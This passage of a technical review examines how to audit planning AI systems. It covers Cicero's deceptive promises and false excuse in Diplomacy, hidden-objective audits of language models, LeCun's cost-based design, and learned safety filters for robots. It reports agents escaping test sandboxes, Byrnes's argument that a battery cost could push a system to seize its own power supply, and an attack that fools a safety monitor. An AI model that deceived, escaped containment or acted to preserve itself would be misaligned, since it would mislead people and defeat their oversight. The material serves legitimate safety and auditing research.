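Park, Goldstein and colleagues dispute the claim in *AI Deception*, a 2023 preprint that the journal *Patterns* published in 2024. They define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require a program to have beliefs or intentions of its own. In their view, making an honest commitment requires meaning it at the time and then keeping it. They searched transcripts of Cicero's games and found failures of both kinds.

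In Park and colleagues' main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because the agreement with Germany came before the promise to England.

The order of the messages is good but not conclusive evidence against a simple change of plan, since a transcript doesn't show which orders Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. The promise was also conditional, so it might not have contradicted any order in the intent, and the filter for contradictions could have let it through. Cicero is unlikely to have planned a deception over several turns, because its planner looks only one turn ahead. But within a turn, the filter that compares eight messages can favour one because it leaves England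 undefended, even if the program contains no intention to mislead.

In another case, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then proposed to Germany that they attack England. This fits the row for a changed plan. Park and colleagues count it as a failure of honesty, but it would be consistent with a claim that Cicero's messages match its plans at the time it sends them. Such cases are unsurprising because the planner's penalty for breaking a promise is small.

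Cicero also sent a plainly false message unrelated to its plans. After an infrastructure failure kept it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Checking this message against the intent would not show that it was false, because an intent lists only orders. The auditor would need a record of the outage and a rule that Cicero must not pose as a person, although Meta's test was designed to show whether it could pass as one.

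*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) acknowledges that the developers aimed for honesty but still classifies Cicero as deceptive, because it defines deception by what a system causes others to accept. The disagreement is partly about what the word "honest" covers. Meta can be right that most messages matched Cicero's current plan, even if Park and colleagues are right that players formed false beliefs. Their examples prove that this happened, but they do not show how often because they are selected cases.

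### Measurements in games with people

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero broke its commitments. They ran 24 games, each with two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. The human players knew they would face a program. They entered their planned orders before each negotiation, marked their own messages as truthful, neutral or a lie, and marked the messages they received as truthful or a lie. Cicero won 20 of the games.

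The researchers trained a parser to extract promised moves from messages. They counted a broken commitment whenever a promised move was missing from the sender's final orders. They counted persuasion only when the recipient submitted a suggested move that had not been in the recipient's original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
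|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The persuasion result is more reliable, because 81% of the cases their method detected were real, compared with only 51% for broken commitments. The method found 71% of the real broken commitments. If the share of detected broken commitments that were real was 40% for people's messages to Cicero and 65% for Cicero's messages to people, both rates of broken commitments would fall to about 0.5% and the difference would disappear.

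Even a low rate of broken promises per message can mean that a player encounters one in most games. The parser flagged 53 of Cicero's 6,960 messages to people. Correcting for false alarms and missed cases gives about 38, or roughly 1.5 per game. The examples that Park and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a rate below 1% per message.

An agent with a fixed vocabulary would be easier to check. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár et al., 2022) gives Diplomacy agents a protocol for negotiating joint plans as formal contracts. A program can compare these contracts with the submitted orders without interpreting English. But the agents can't discuss anything the protocol can't express.

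Auditors should not rely on recipients' impressions of whether a message is a lie. People suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages but in only 7.1% of other people's, although the parser found that Cicero broke fewer commitments. In messages between people, senders marked 45 as lies. Recipients marked 162 as lies and were right about five.

People also lied more often to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent, and people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people, so the rate for Cicero is less than three times the rate for people, rather than about six times.

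There is no corresponding count of Cicero's own lies. The study logged 2,632 of Cicero's intents but used them to measure persuasion. Broken commitments are identified by comparing only the message with the final orders, so counting them does not distinguish lies from changed plans. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change as deception even if the sender did not intend to deceive. Checking each message against the logged intents would address the dispute more directly.

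One test of whether conversation helps Cicero win used 180 games between copies of Cicero. The most useful kind of message added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This suggests that Cicero wins mainly through tactics, though messages may matter more against people.

### Looking for an objective that nobody recorded

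Cicero can be checked in this way because its developers gave the plan a fixed place in the program. An ordinary language model has no such record of its goals. In 2025 Anthropic organised a blind audit in which auditors had to identify the hidden objective of a language model it had trained. Because Anthropic had planted the objective, it could tell whether an answer was right, which is impossible with an objective that a model acquired by accident.

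The survey *AI Deception* (2025) divides methods for detecting deception into external and internal analyses. Park and colleagues describe an external method that checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and an internal one that tries to read from the activations whether the model represents a sentence as true, whatever its output.

Neither method replaces a recorded plan. A model whose messages always misstate its objective in the same way would pass the consistency check. Reading the activations might reveal that the stated objective is false, but would not by itself reveal the real one. If the messages never mention the objective, as with Cicero's omission, there may be no false sentence to detect. The auditor then has to guess the objective and test each guess, for example by finding situations in which that objective would change the model's behaviour.

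Cicero's log does not remove this difficulty entirely. As with the Sokoban plans, an auditor who knows the planned orders still cannot tell from them which features of a position the value network has learned to reward.

### Planners that send no messages

If the campus delivery robot never describes its plans, an auditor can still compare its planned route with the route it took, but a difference is not evidence of dishonesty. A robot that replans at every step often abandons an earlier plan for good reasons, such as a van blocking the road.

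If the robot has a screen, the auditor can compare the displayed route with the selected plan, as in the first section. But if the plan is a sequence of latent states, someone must first translate it into a statement such as "the robot will enter the cycle path", and a translation error can make an accurate display look false.

To find omissions, the auditor also needs a rule about what the robot must disclose. The university could require the robot to flash a light at least three seconds before it crosses the cycle path. If the auditor then found a planned crossing in the log but no flash, that would be a breach, even though the robot had communicated nothing false.

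## LeCun's proposal to build the limits into the planner

Cicero's filters check a message only after the language model has written it. Yann LeCun wants limits built into the choice of every action, as costs that the planner has to keep low. An auditor could then read the limits in the program instead of inferring them from behaviour. LeCun published the idea in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and now pursues it at AMI Labs, a company he founded after leaving Meta. According to Tech Times, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round in March 2026.

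### The architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) is a position paper that proposes a design for an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state, and a world model predicts later states. A cost module rates each state with a single number, and a memory stores states with their costs. The actor proposes actions and serves as the planner. A configurator prepares the other modules for each task.

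This number covers more than the cost in earlier sections, which recorded only breaches. LeCun's cost also includes the task, so delivering a parcel lowers it and a collision raises it. It has two parts:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

The terms $IC_i$ make up the intrinsic cost, which designers fix in advance and training does not change. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery, among others. The terms $TC_j$ make up the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$.

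The actor plans much as PlaNet does, but it minimises the sum of $C(s)$ over the predicted states. It can use the gradients of this sum to adjust the whole sequence of actions, instead of drawing new sequences at random.

### The case for writing limits as costs

In slides from a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) asks for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". A transcript of a talk in Paris, in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, shows that he is contrasting these systems with large language models. Fine-tuning gives a language model a tendency to refuse certain requests, but an unusual prompt may get around it. A planner that minimises cost calculates the cost of each plan before it acts, even in situations that never came up in training. A user can give the planner a new task, but the fixed terms of its cost function stay in the program.

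LeCun adds that an objective is easier to write than a complete behaviour and works better in unexpected situations. When a parked van moves, the delivery robot can work out another route if designers penalise it for being on the cycle path, but not if they only program it to turn left at the van.

The design appeals to an auditor because the fixed terms form a list. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary of the 2022 paper, includes violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" in the intrinsic cost. An auditor could compare these constraints with the mandate line by line and notice that the cycle path is missing. AMI Labs states a similar intention on its website, where it describes systems that plan actions "subject to safety guardrails".

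LeCun has also commented on the incidents of 2026, in which language-model agents got out of their test environments. Forlini (2026) interviewed him about them for Fortune in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He repeated the point in Seoul on 12 October, where he attributed attacks on South Korean financial firms to leaky sandboxes and a lack of security expertise, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. He expects future objective-driven systems to check safety constraints before they act, but concedes that this is not simple to build.

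LeCun's diagnosis supports better containment more than cost terms. If the agents did what people asked, the limit was missing from the request, and a planner whose cost function omitted the same limit would have done the same. A cost term that penalized leaving the test environment would have helped only if the world model could predict which commands lead outside it. The two text-based world models in *False Prophets* rarely predicted the output of scripts that depended on things such as the network.

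### Whether the limits bind at every decision

The 2022 design allows two exceptions, the first of which concerns the weights. A limit in LeCun's formula is one term in a sum, so enough progress on the task can outweigh it, just as it can outweigh the fixed penalty in the first section. The configurator can also lower a limit's weight without changing the fixed term. An auditor who confirms that nobody has changed the code of the intrinsic cost therefore also needs a log of the weights on each trip. This problem disappears if "subject to safety guardrails" means that the planner rejects every plan over the limit, as SafeDreamer's admission test does.

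The second exception is that the agent does not always plan. LeCun calls planning Mode-2. In Mode-1, a policy turns the perceived state directly into an action, without using the world model or the cost. Because planning is slow, the agent can train the policy to imitate its plans and then act without them. The policy may have learned to avoid the cycle path, but nothing checks its actions against the limit before the robot takes them. The cost module can still rate the states the robot passes through, so a breach would appear in the log afterwards. An auditor should find out which actions come from the policy, especially because a robot has the least time to plan when a cyclist suddenly appears.

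### Writing a limit as a cost on latent states

The intrinsic cost has to rate predicted states as well as the present one. A battery gauge measures only the current charge, so the cost term has to estimate the charge at the end of a plan from the latent state. For limits such as "on the cycle path" or "too close to a person", designers would probably train a classifier on labelled examples and then freeze it. LeCun wants it frozen so that the limit can't drift, but freezing also preserves any mistakes in the classifier. The auditor would also have to examine a neural network instead of the readable rule LeCun proposed.

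How hard it is to write such a limit depends on how the latent state relates to the world. LeCun's 2022 paper recommends a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the next latent state without generating the next image. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves when one version, LeJEPA, recovers the true variables behind the images, such as positions or joint angles.

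Let $z$ be the $N$ true variables at one moment and $z'$ their values a little later. The camera turns them into an image, the encoder turns the image into a latent state, and $h$ stands for both steps together. Training solves

$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_N)$$

The first part gives neighbouring moments similar latent states. The condition requires the latent variables to follow independent normal distributions, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same latent state. Now suppose the true variables are also independent and normally distributed, and change according to

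$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is new random noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two moments. Their Theorem 1 then shows that every optimal encoder satisfies $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. The latent state contains all the true variables, undistorted but possibly turned.

The proof compares how strongly latent variables correlate between the two moments. The correlation is $\rho$ for a latent variable that depends linearly on the true ones, but only $\rho^2$ for a quadratic part, $\rho^3$ for a cubic part, and so on. With $\rho = 0.9$, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Any curved distortion therefore makes neighbouring latent states less alike, so training can always improve by removing it.

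By Theorem 2, only the normal distribution guarantees a linear result, at least among worlds whose variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by added noise. But many limits concern variables that are either true or false, such as whether someone is standing in front of the robot, and these are not normally distributed.

### The robot-arm test and what it means for an audit

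Klindt and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with two joints, giving the encoder only images of the arm. They measured recovery by $R^2$, the share of variation that a linear formula explains. When they drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, $R^2$ reached 0.95. When the images came from an agent trained to reach targets, it never exceeded 0.5. The agent's data violated several assumptions at once, since the angles were not normally distributed, the two joints changed at different rates, and the joints had limits. The test does not show which of these lowered $R^2$.

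The figure of 0.5 measures how well the true angles predict the latent state, but an auditor wants to read the angles from the latent state. This worked moderately well with images eight frames apart, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8 for each joint. With images one frame apart, the second joint's angle was unreadable ($R^2$ of −0.03). So the same arm and training method can produce a readable or an unreadable latent state, depending on how the data was collected.

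The delivery robot's logs resemble the agent's data, because the robot was always on its way to an addressee. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that approximates a random walk, which would be unsafe on a real cycle path, but the university could collect such data on a closed course. Whichever data the university uses, an auditor should ask where it came from and then test the variables that the mandate mentions by comparing measured positions with those that a linear probe decodes from the latent state.

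Even in the ideal case, the unknown rotation can make a limit fail. Suppose the robot's true position is $(x, y)$, the cycle path lies where $x > 1$, and the encoder rotates positions by 90 degrees, so that the latent state is $(-y, x)$. A robot at $(1.5, 0)$ is on the path, but its latent state is $(0, 1.5)$, so a cost term that checks whether the first number exceeds 1 misses the breach. Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning in the latent space gives the same plans as planning with the true variables, but only for costs that a rotation leaves unchanged. Distance to a goal can meet this condition if the same encoder also processes an image of the goal, but a penalty for being where $x > 1$ does not.

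The remedy is to find the rotation from measured positions and use it to translate the limit into the latent space. If the cost term is fixed, the encoder must stay fixed too, because retraining it may produce a different rotation, and the cost term would then check the wrong direction.

When training falls short of the optimum, Theorem 3 limits the damage:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z)-Qz\rVert^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

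Here $\delta$ is how far the training loss lies above its minimum, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the latent variables are from being uncorrelated with variance 1. With $\rho = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.018$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.12. But it applies to the average error over states, and a planner may steer towards rare states where the error is much larger.

The theorem also assumes that the latent state has as many variables as the world. In a test with eight true variables, encoders with fewer latent variables recovered as many as they had room for and did poorly on the rest. Klindt and colleagues leave open which variables an encoder keeps, so it could lose one that determines whether a plan is safe.

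### What the critic adds

The intrinsic cost covers only the states in the plan. If the plan ends before the robot reaches the cycle path, the critic has to predict the breach. The critic learns from the agent's memory by comparing its forecast for a stored state with the intrinsic cost recorded some time later. If the robot has never encountered wet leaves, the memory has no record of them making it slide onto the path. The memory may also contain states that the world model only predicted, and the critic can then learn the world model's errors.

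Because LeCun adds the two parts together, a wrong forecast can also override a correct fixed term. In this simplified example, the robot can cross the cycle path at once, where crossing is forbidden, or take a detour to the permitted crossing:

| Plan | Intrinsic cost during the plan | Critic's forecast of later cost | Total used by the planner | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
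| Take the detour | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The fixed intrinsic cost correctly penalizes the breach, but the critic overestimates the cost of the detour, so the robot crosses at once. An auditor who checked only the intrinsic cost would find nothing wrong. Auditors have to check the intrinsic cost and the critic separately, and a limit that must hold should not be in the same sum as a learned forecast.

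### Whether the predictions are right

LeJEPA's theorem is about how the encoder represents a state. Klindt and colleagues note that a system still has to learn how its actions change that state. Every cost term depends on this learning, because each term scores the state that the world model predicts. Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal covered in the next section, also relies on a world model.

Tech Times describes a stress test from May 2026 by Lucas Maes and colleagues, including LeCun, on a platform called stable-worldmodel. In one task, where a simulated agent has to push an object into position, one model succeeded in about 50.8% of attempts under normal conditions. Its success rate fell to about 12% with a differently coloured agent and to about 6% with a differently coloured background. The prediction errors of successful and failed plans overlapped heavily, so a low prediction error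 was little evidence that a plan would work. A failed push does not necessarily breach a limit, but a robot that depends on the colour of the background might also misjudge a cycle path after the university repaints it.

### Scoring a plan at the wrong time step

A planner with an accurate world model can still fail because of how it scores its plans. Vesessook and Yang tested this in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), using planners like the one in *LeWorldModel* (2026), a JEPA system with 15 million parameters that learns from camera images. Such a planner optimises a plan of $H$ steps but carries out only the first $K$ before planning again. If it scores only the state at step $H$, the score depends on a step that the robot never reaches under that plan.

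Suppose the delivery robot plans 15 steps, carries out the first five and then plans again. One plan goes straight to the door, and another waits for five steps first. Both end at the door, so they get the same score. If the robot picks the second plan, it waits for five steps and may then choose to wait again. Someone who sees it standing still might blame the world model, although every prediction was right.

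Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the state at step $K$ repaired two standard tasks, and that adding up costs along the way substantially repaired a broader set. LeCun's design also adds up costs along the way. Enforcing limits requires this too, because a plan can cross the cycle path at step 3 and still end at a permitted spot.

On a navigation task designed to mislead the planner, better timing was not enough. The best single-number cost reached 26.5%, while planners that used intermediate waypoints and a local controller reached between 78.8% and 92.7%. This does not refute LeCun's design, which also envisages planning at several levels, but each waypoint adds a decision an auditor has to check against the limits. Vesessook and Yang recommend that developers report how often the system replans, which time step it scores and how it turns plans into movements. An auditor who receives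 only the world model's accuracy should ask for all three.

### Whether the robot carries out the plan that someone inspected

Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, studied world-action models, robot controllers that link predicting the future with choosing actions. They found that small changes to the camera data can make the robot fail its task even though the predicted future changes little. A safety monitor that looks only at the predicted future could therefore approve an action that does not lead to that future. The attack assumes access to the image data inside the system, and they do not claim that a pattern on a real wall would have the same effect.

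LeCun's Mode-2 is less exposed to this mismatch because the world model calculates each rollout from the proposed actions. An auditor can feed the logged command back into the world model and check that it produces the inspected rollout. The check would still pass if an attacker had altered the camera image, since the action and the rollout would both be based on the same false state. The check also does not apply to Mode-1, which has no rollout.

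Comparing the prediction with what happens next can catch more. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) describes a small verifier that checks during execution whether the predicted future still fits the camera images, and makes the robot plan again if it does not. On six real tasks, this raised average success by 13.33% over always carrying out 64 actions at a time. The verifier can stop a robot drifting towards the cycle path, but only once the drift is visible.

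### The objection that nobody knows what to write

The most detailed published criticism of the intrinsic cost's content is Byrnes's *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes argues that some of LeCun's suggestions would work against human control. For example, if a capable system has a cost for a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by securing its own power supply. He argues that leaving out the battery term would not help much, because control over one's surroundings is useful for almost any goal.

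LeCun also suggests cost terms that would make a system friendly, such as one that lowers the cost when people nearby are happy. Byrnes guesses that people would label video frames, a network would learn to predict the labels, and designers would freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost. The network would then have to rate situations unlike the labelled ones, and the critic would have to forecast costs for plans unlike anything the system has done. Because the planner searches for low cost, it may find exactly the situations that the frozen network or the critic misjudges. In one of Byrnes's examples, the system makes films of happy people with odd textures because the frozen network rates them extremely highly.

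This is the selection effect from the first section. It also applies to narrow limits, but the problem is smaller there. A university can define what counts as being on the cycle path, measure it with a camera and correct the classifier when it fails. There is no agreed way to measure whether "people are well". LeCun's proposal is therefore much more plausible for a delivery robot than for the very capable systems that worry Byrnes.

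Byrnes anticipates the reply that a position paper may leave details for later. He answers that the motivation of a powerful new kind of agent is not a detail, and that work on the rest should stop until someone has solved that problem. LeCun's remarks in Seoul, which were not addressed to Byrnes, suggest that he instead regards the remaining difficulties as engineering problems.

The ban that Cohen and colleagues propose on certain planners would also cover a sufficiently capable version of LeCun's design. That version would be a long-term planning agent in their sense, because LeCun writes that the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise intrinsic cost "over the long run", and its critic estimates costs beyond the end of each plan. Fixed cost terms would not exempt it, because the testing dilemma also applies to mistakes in those terms.

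## Safety filters and statistical guarantees for robots that plan with a learned model

LeCun would write limits into the objective that the planner minimises. A safety filter leaves the planner unchanged and checks each proposed action just before the robot carries it out, replacing any that would lead to a breach. Younger's planners had no such fallback, although their world model predicted most of the breaches.

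A safety filter could make an audit much easier. If it stops every dangerous action, the robot stays within its limits even when its goal is wrong, and the auditor can examine the filter alone. But recent filters use a learned world model to recognise danger, so they can make the same mistakes as a planner that uses one. Several research groups have tried to detect these mistakes or put a statistical bound on them.

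### A filter that learns what a spill looks like

Older safety filters need equations for how the robot and its surroundings move, and a formula for the limit, such as a minimum distance. Nobody has written either for a soft bag of sweets. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter that learns both from camera images. They tested it on a Franka Research 3 robot arm, which had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any.

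The world model learned from 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled sweets on the table. People marked the images that showed a spill. A classifier $\ell$ then learned to give a latent state $z$ a negative score if $z$ represents a failure and a positive score otherwise.

These labels cover only spills that have already happened, when it is too late to act. The filter also has to recognise states in which a spill is still invisible but no action can prevent it. It does this with a safety value $V$, which satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

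$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\Big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the state the world model predicts after action $a$, and $V(z)$ is the lowest score the robot will encounter from now on if it always takes the safest action. Because $V(z)$ is a minimum rather than a sum of rewards and penalties, no number of good steps can make up for a bad one.

Suppose the delivery robot's score is its distance from the cycle path in metres, and is negative on the path:

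| Situation | Score now | Lowest score with the best braking | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m from the path, driving slowly | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 m from the path, driving fast | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The classifier gives both robots the same score. The safety value shows that the second is certain to end up on the path.

Before each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to and applies the rule

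$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{proposed}} & \text{if } V(z') > \epsilon \\ a_{\text{safest}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In theory $\epsilon$ can be 0. On the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.3 to allow for numerical errors and delays.

The latent state has too many dimensions for an exact solution, so a reinforcement learning algorithm estimates $V$ from rollouts. To make the calculation converge, it uses a discounted version of the equation:

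$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\Big\}$$

An auditor should ask for the discount factor $\gamma$, because it can hide distant failures. Suppose the score stays at 2 until an unavoidable failure, when it drops to −0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is above 0 whenever the failure is 23 or more steps away, so a filter with a threshold of 0 would let the robot continue. Raising the threshold to 0.3 extends the warning from 22 steps before the failure to 38.

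### What the first filter prevented

Nakamura and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. In tests from 250 positions where a collision was avoidable, the image-based filter avoided it 240 times, and a filter that received the true position and the equations of motion avoided it 246 times. When the researchers removed right turns from the training data, the image-based filter treated positions as unsafe if only a right turn could have prevented a collision. That error was cautious, but gaps in training data can also lead a filter to treat unsafe positions as safe.

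In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking either over. It succeeded in 64% of 50 runs without a filter and in 80% with the filter, and it toppled a block in all the other runs. In one recording of an unsafe run, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, whereas the classifier detected no failure until step 28.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested a filter that blocks actions when the estimated risk of a breach exceeds a threshold. At the filter's stricter setting, the robot toppled blocks in 22% of runs but left the task unfinished in 70%. Studies of filters therefore usually report three outcomes: success, failure (a breach) and incompletion (neither).

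One test on the real arm used a deliberately bad policy, trained on bags sealed on the inside so that it learned to lift them by the wrong end. With open bags, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to 4 of 15, and in three of those four only a single Skittle fell out. A well-trained policy lost one Skittle in one run with the filter and in one run without it, so the filter did not interfere with it.

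The same filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours and on a table covered with a black cloth, but it failed with two kinds of M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, so the world model still predicted that they would move like Skittles bags. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a familiar appearance that the filter will work. Nakamura and colleagues also say that their implementation has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the estimated safety value can all be wrong.

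### Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

A world model can also wrongly predict that an unsafe action will end safely. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a simulated car driving into a forbidden area that is missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will suddenly reappear in a safe place, so a filter that relies on the prediction does not detect the danger.

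Their filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble, a group of $K$ predictors that start from different random weights. For each action, predictor $k$ gives a probability distribution $p_k$ over the next latent state. UNISafe measures how far the predictors disagree:

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. If the outcome is random and every predictor models this correctly, they all give the same broad distribution and $u$ is 0. If each predictor puts most of its probability on a different outcome, $u$ is large. So $u$ reflects a lack of knowledge rather than ordinary randomness. UNISafe counts any predicted step with $u$ above a threshold as a failure and includes these failures when it computes the safety value, so the arm avoids unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

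The threshold strongly affects how many unsafe states the filter detects. In a test with a forbidden area that never appeared in training, the filter detected 95% of unsafe states, but only 43% when Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3. They therefore set the threshold using conformal prediction.

### How conformal prediction sets a bound

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound for the next one. Suppose engineers have measured 99 prediction errors on data that they did not use for training, and accept a 10% chance that the next error will exceed the bound. They sort the errors and take the one in position

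$$\lceil (1-0.1)(99+1) \rceil = 90$$

The bound is the 90th smallest of the 99 earlier errors. If the next error is no different in kind from those, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when all the errors are ordered together, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and therefore within the bound. This holds for any world model and any distribution of errors, though a bad model gets a large bound.

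The condition is exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. It fails if the engineers calibrate in summer and the robot drives in autumn. It also fails for consecutive steps of one trip, because one large error on a wet bend often follows another. Seo and colleagues therefore compute one score per recording and apply the rule to those scores. Each score is a level that all but a small fraction of the recording's steps stay below.

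The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 99 errors in the set, a particular bound's coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky bound might cover only 85%. More calibration data reduces this variation.

An auditor has to check what the guarantee covers in each application. All of UNISafe's calibration recordings show familiar situations, so the guarantee limits false alarms: most steps in most familiar recordings stay below the threshold. It does not imply that the filter will notice an unfamiliar situation. The evidence for that comes from experiments. In one, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three from 1,000 starting positions:

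| Filter | Success | Failure | Incompletion | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter of 2025 | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last version had the fewest failures but completed fewer tasks than the arm without a filter. An auditor who looked only at the failure rate would choose the last version.

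Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm playing the block game Jenga to replay 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the earlier filter. Seo and colleagues say their guarantee applies only to the component that detects unfamiliar steps.

### Choosing the limit while the robot is running

The filters described so far each enforce a fixed limit and must be retrained for a new one. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the limit by giving the robot an image of what it must avoid, for example sweets lying in a certain part of a table. The filter compares the current latent state with that of the image and keeps the two sufficiently different. During training, any image from the world model's data could serve as the forbidden one, so the filter learned to handle many limits.

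The world model's own measure of similarity was not good enough, because two latent states can be close for reasons unrelated to the limit. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained another network to measure similarity by position, the relevant feature here. With this network, the filter kept the simulated car out of the forbidden area from 92.4% of the safe starting positions, compared with 83.6% without it and 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed area.

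Conformal prediction sets the threshold at which two images are similar enough to count as the same failure. People label pairs that should match, and the threshold is set so that a chosen share of these pairs do. This guarantee limits missed failures, whereas UNISafe's limits false alarms. When the calibration pairs defined the forbidden radius as 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 or 0.57 metres, respectively. Each average is outside the radius, but it could hide a few trips that came too close.

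When a real robot arm swept sweets across a table in 30 replayed recordings, the sweets were too close to the forbidden place less than 2% of the time. The filter also recognised a forbidden region that the team's separately trained filters missed, which lay between two of the regions those filters were trained on.

AnySafe works only for the kinds of images in the world model's training data. Its calibration also covers only the similarity score, but the filter applies the same threshold to its estimated safety value, which has its own errors. An audit record has to include the image used in each run, because the limit depends on that image as well as the software.

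### When all the predictors agree and are wrong

Disagreement within an ensemble is a poor warning if its members share a mistake, as already seemed possible with CAP and the new cycle path. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrate this with a simulated car that drives through a slippery zone, which makes it 1.5 times as fast as in any of the 1,500 training drives. UNISafe's disagreement score was about the same inside and outside the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. Another filter, ACoFi, checks whether the estimated safety values are consistent with each other, and they were, because they all came from the same wrong world model.

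Cao and Bansal use the prediction error itself. At each step, their filter compares the latent state $\hat{z}_t$ that the world model predicted with the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new camera image:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert$$

From recent errors it calculates a radius $q$. It then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds:

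$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat{z}_{t+1}\rVert \le q} V(z)$$

When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors rose, the radius grew and the filter steered away in time.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that keeps adjusting its error rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and a smaller $\alpha_t$ gives a larger radius. With the paper's settings, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each error that exceeds the radius lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, and each error that doesn't raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one error in five exceeds the radius. The rule doesn't need exchangeability because it adjusts $\alpha_t$ after each observed error. However, the filter also caps the radius, because it might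 otherwise consider latent states that correspond to nothing real, and the cap comes from ordinary conformal prediction, which does need exchangeability.

Their theorem combines the two. For a new run of $T$ steps that is exchangeable with the calibration runs,

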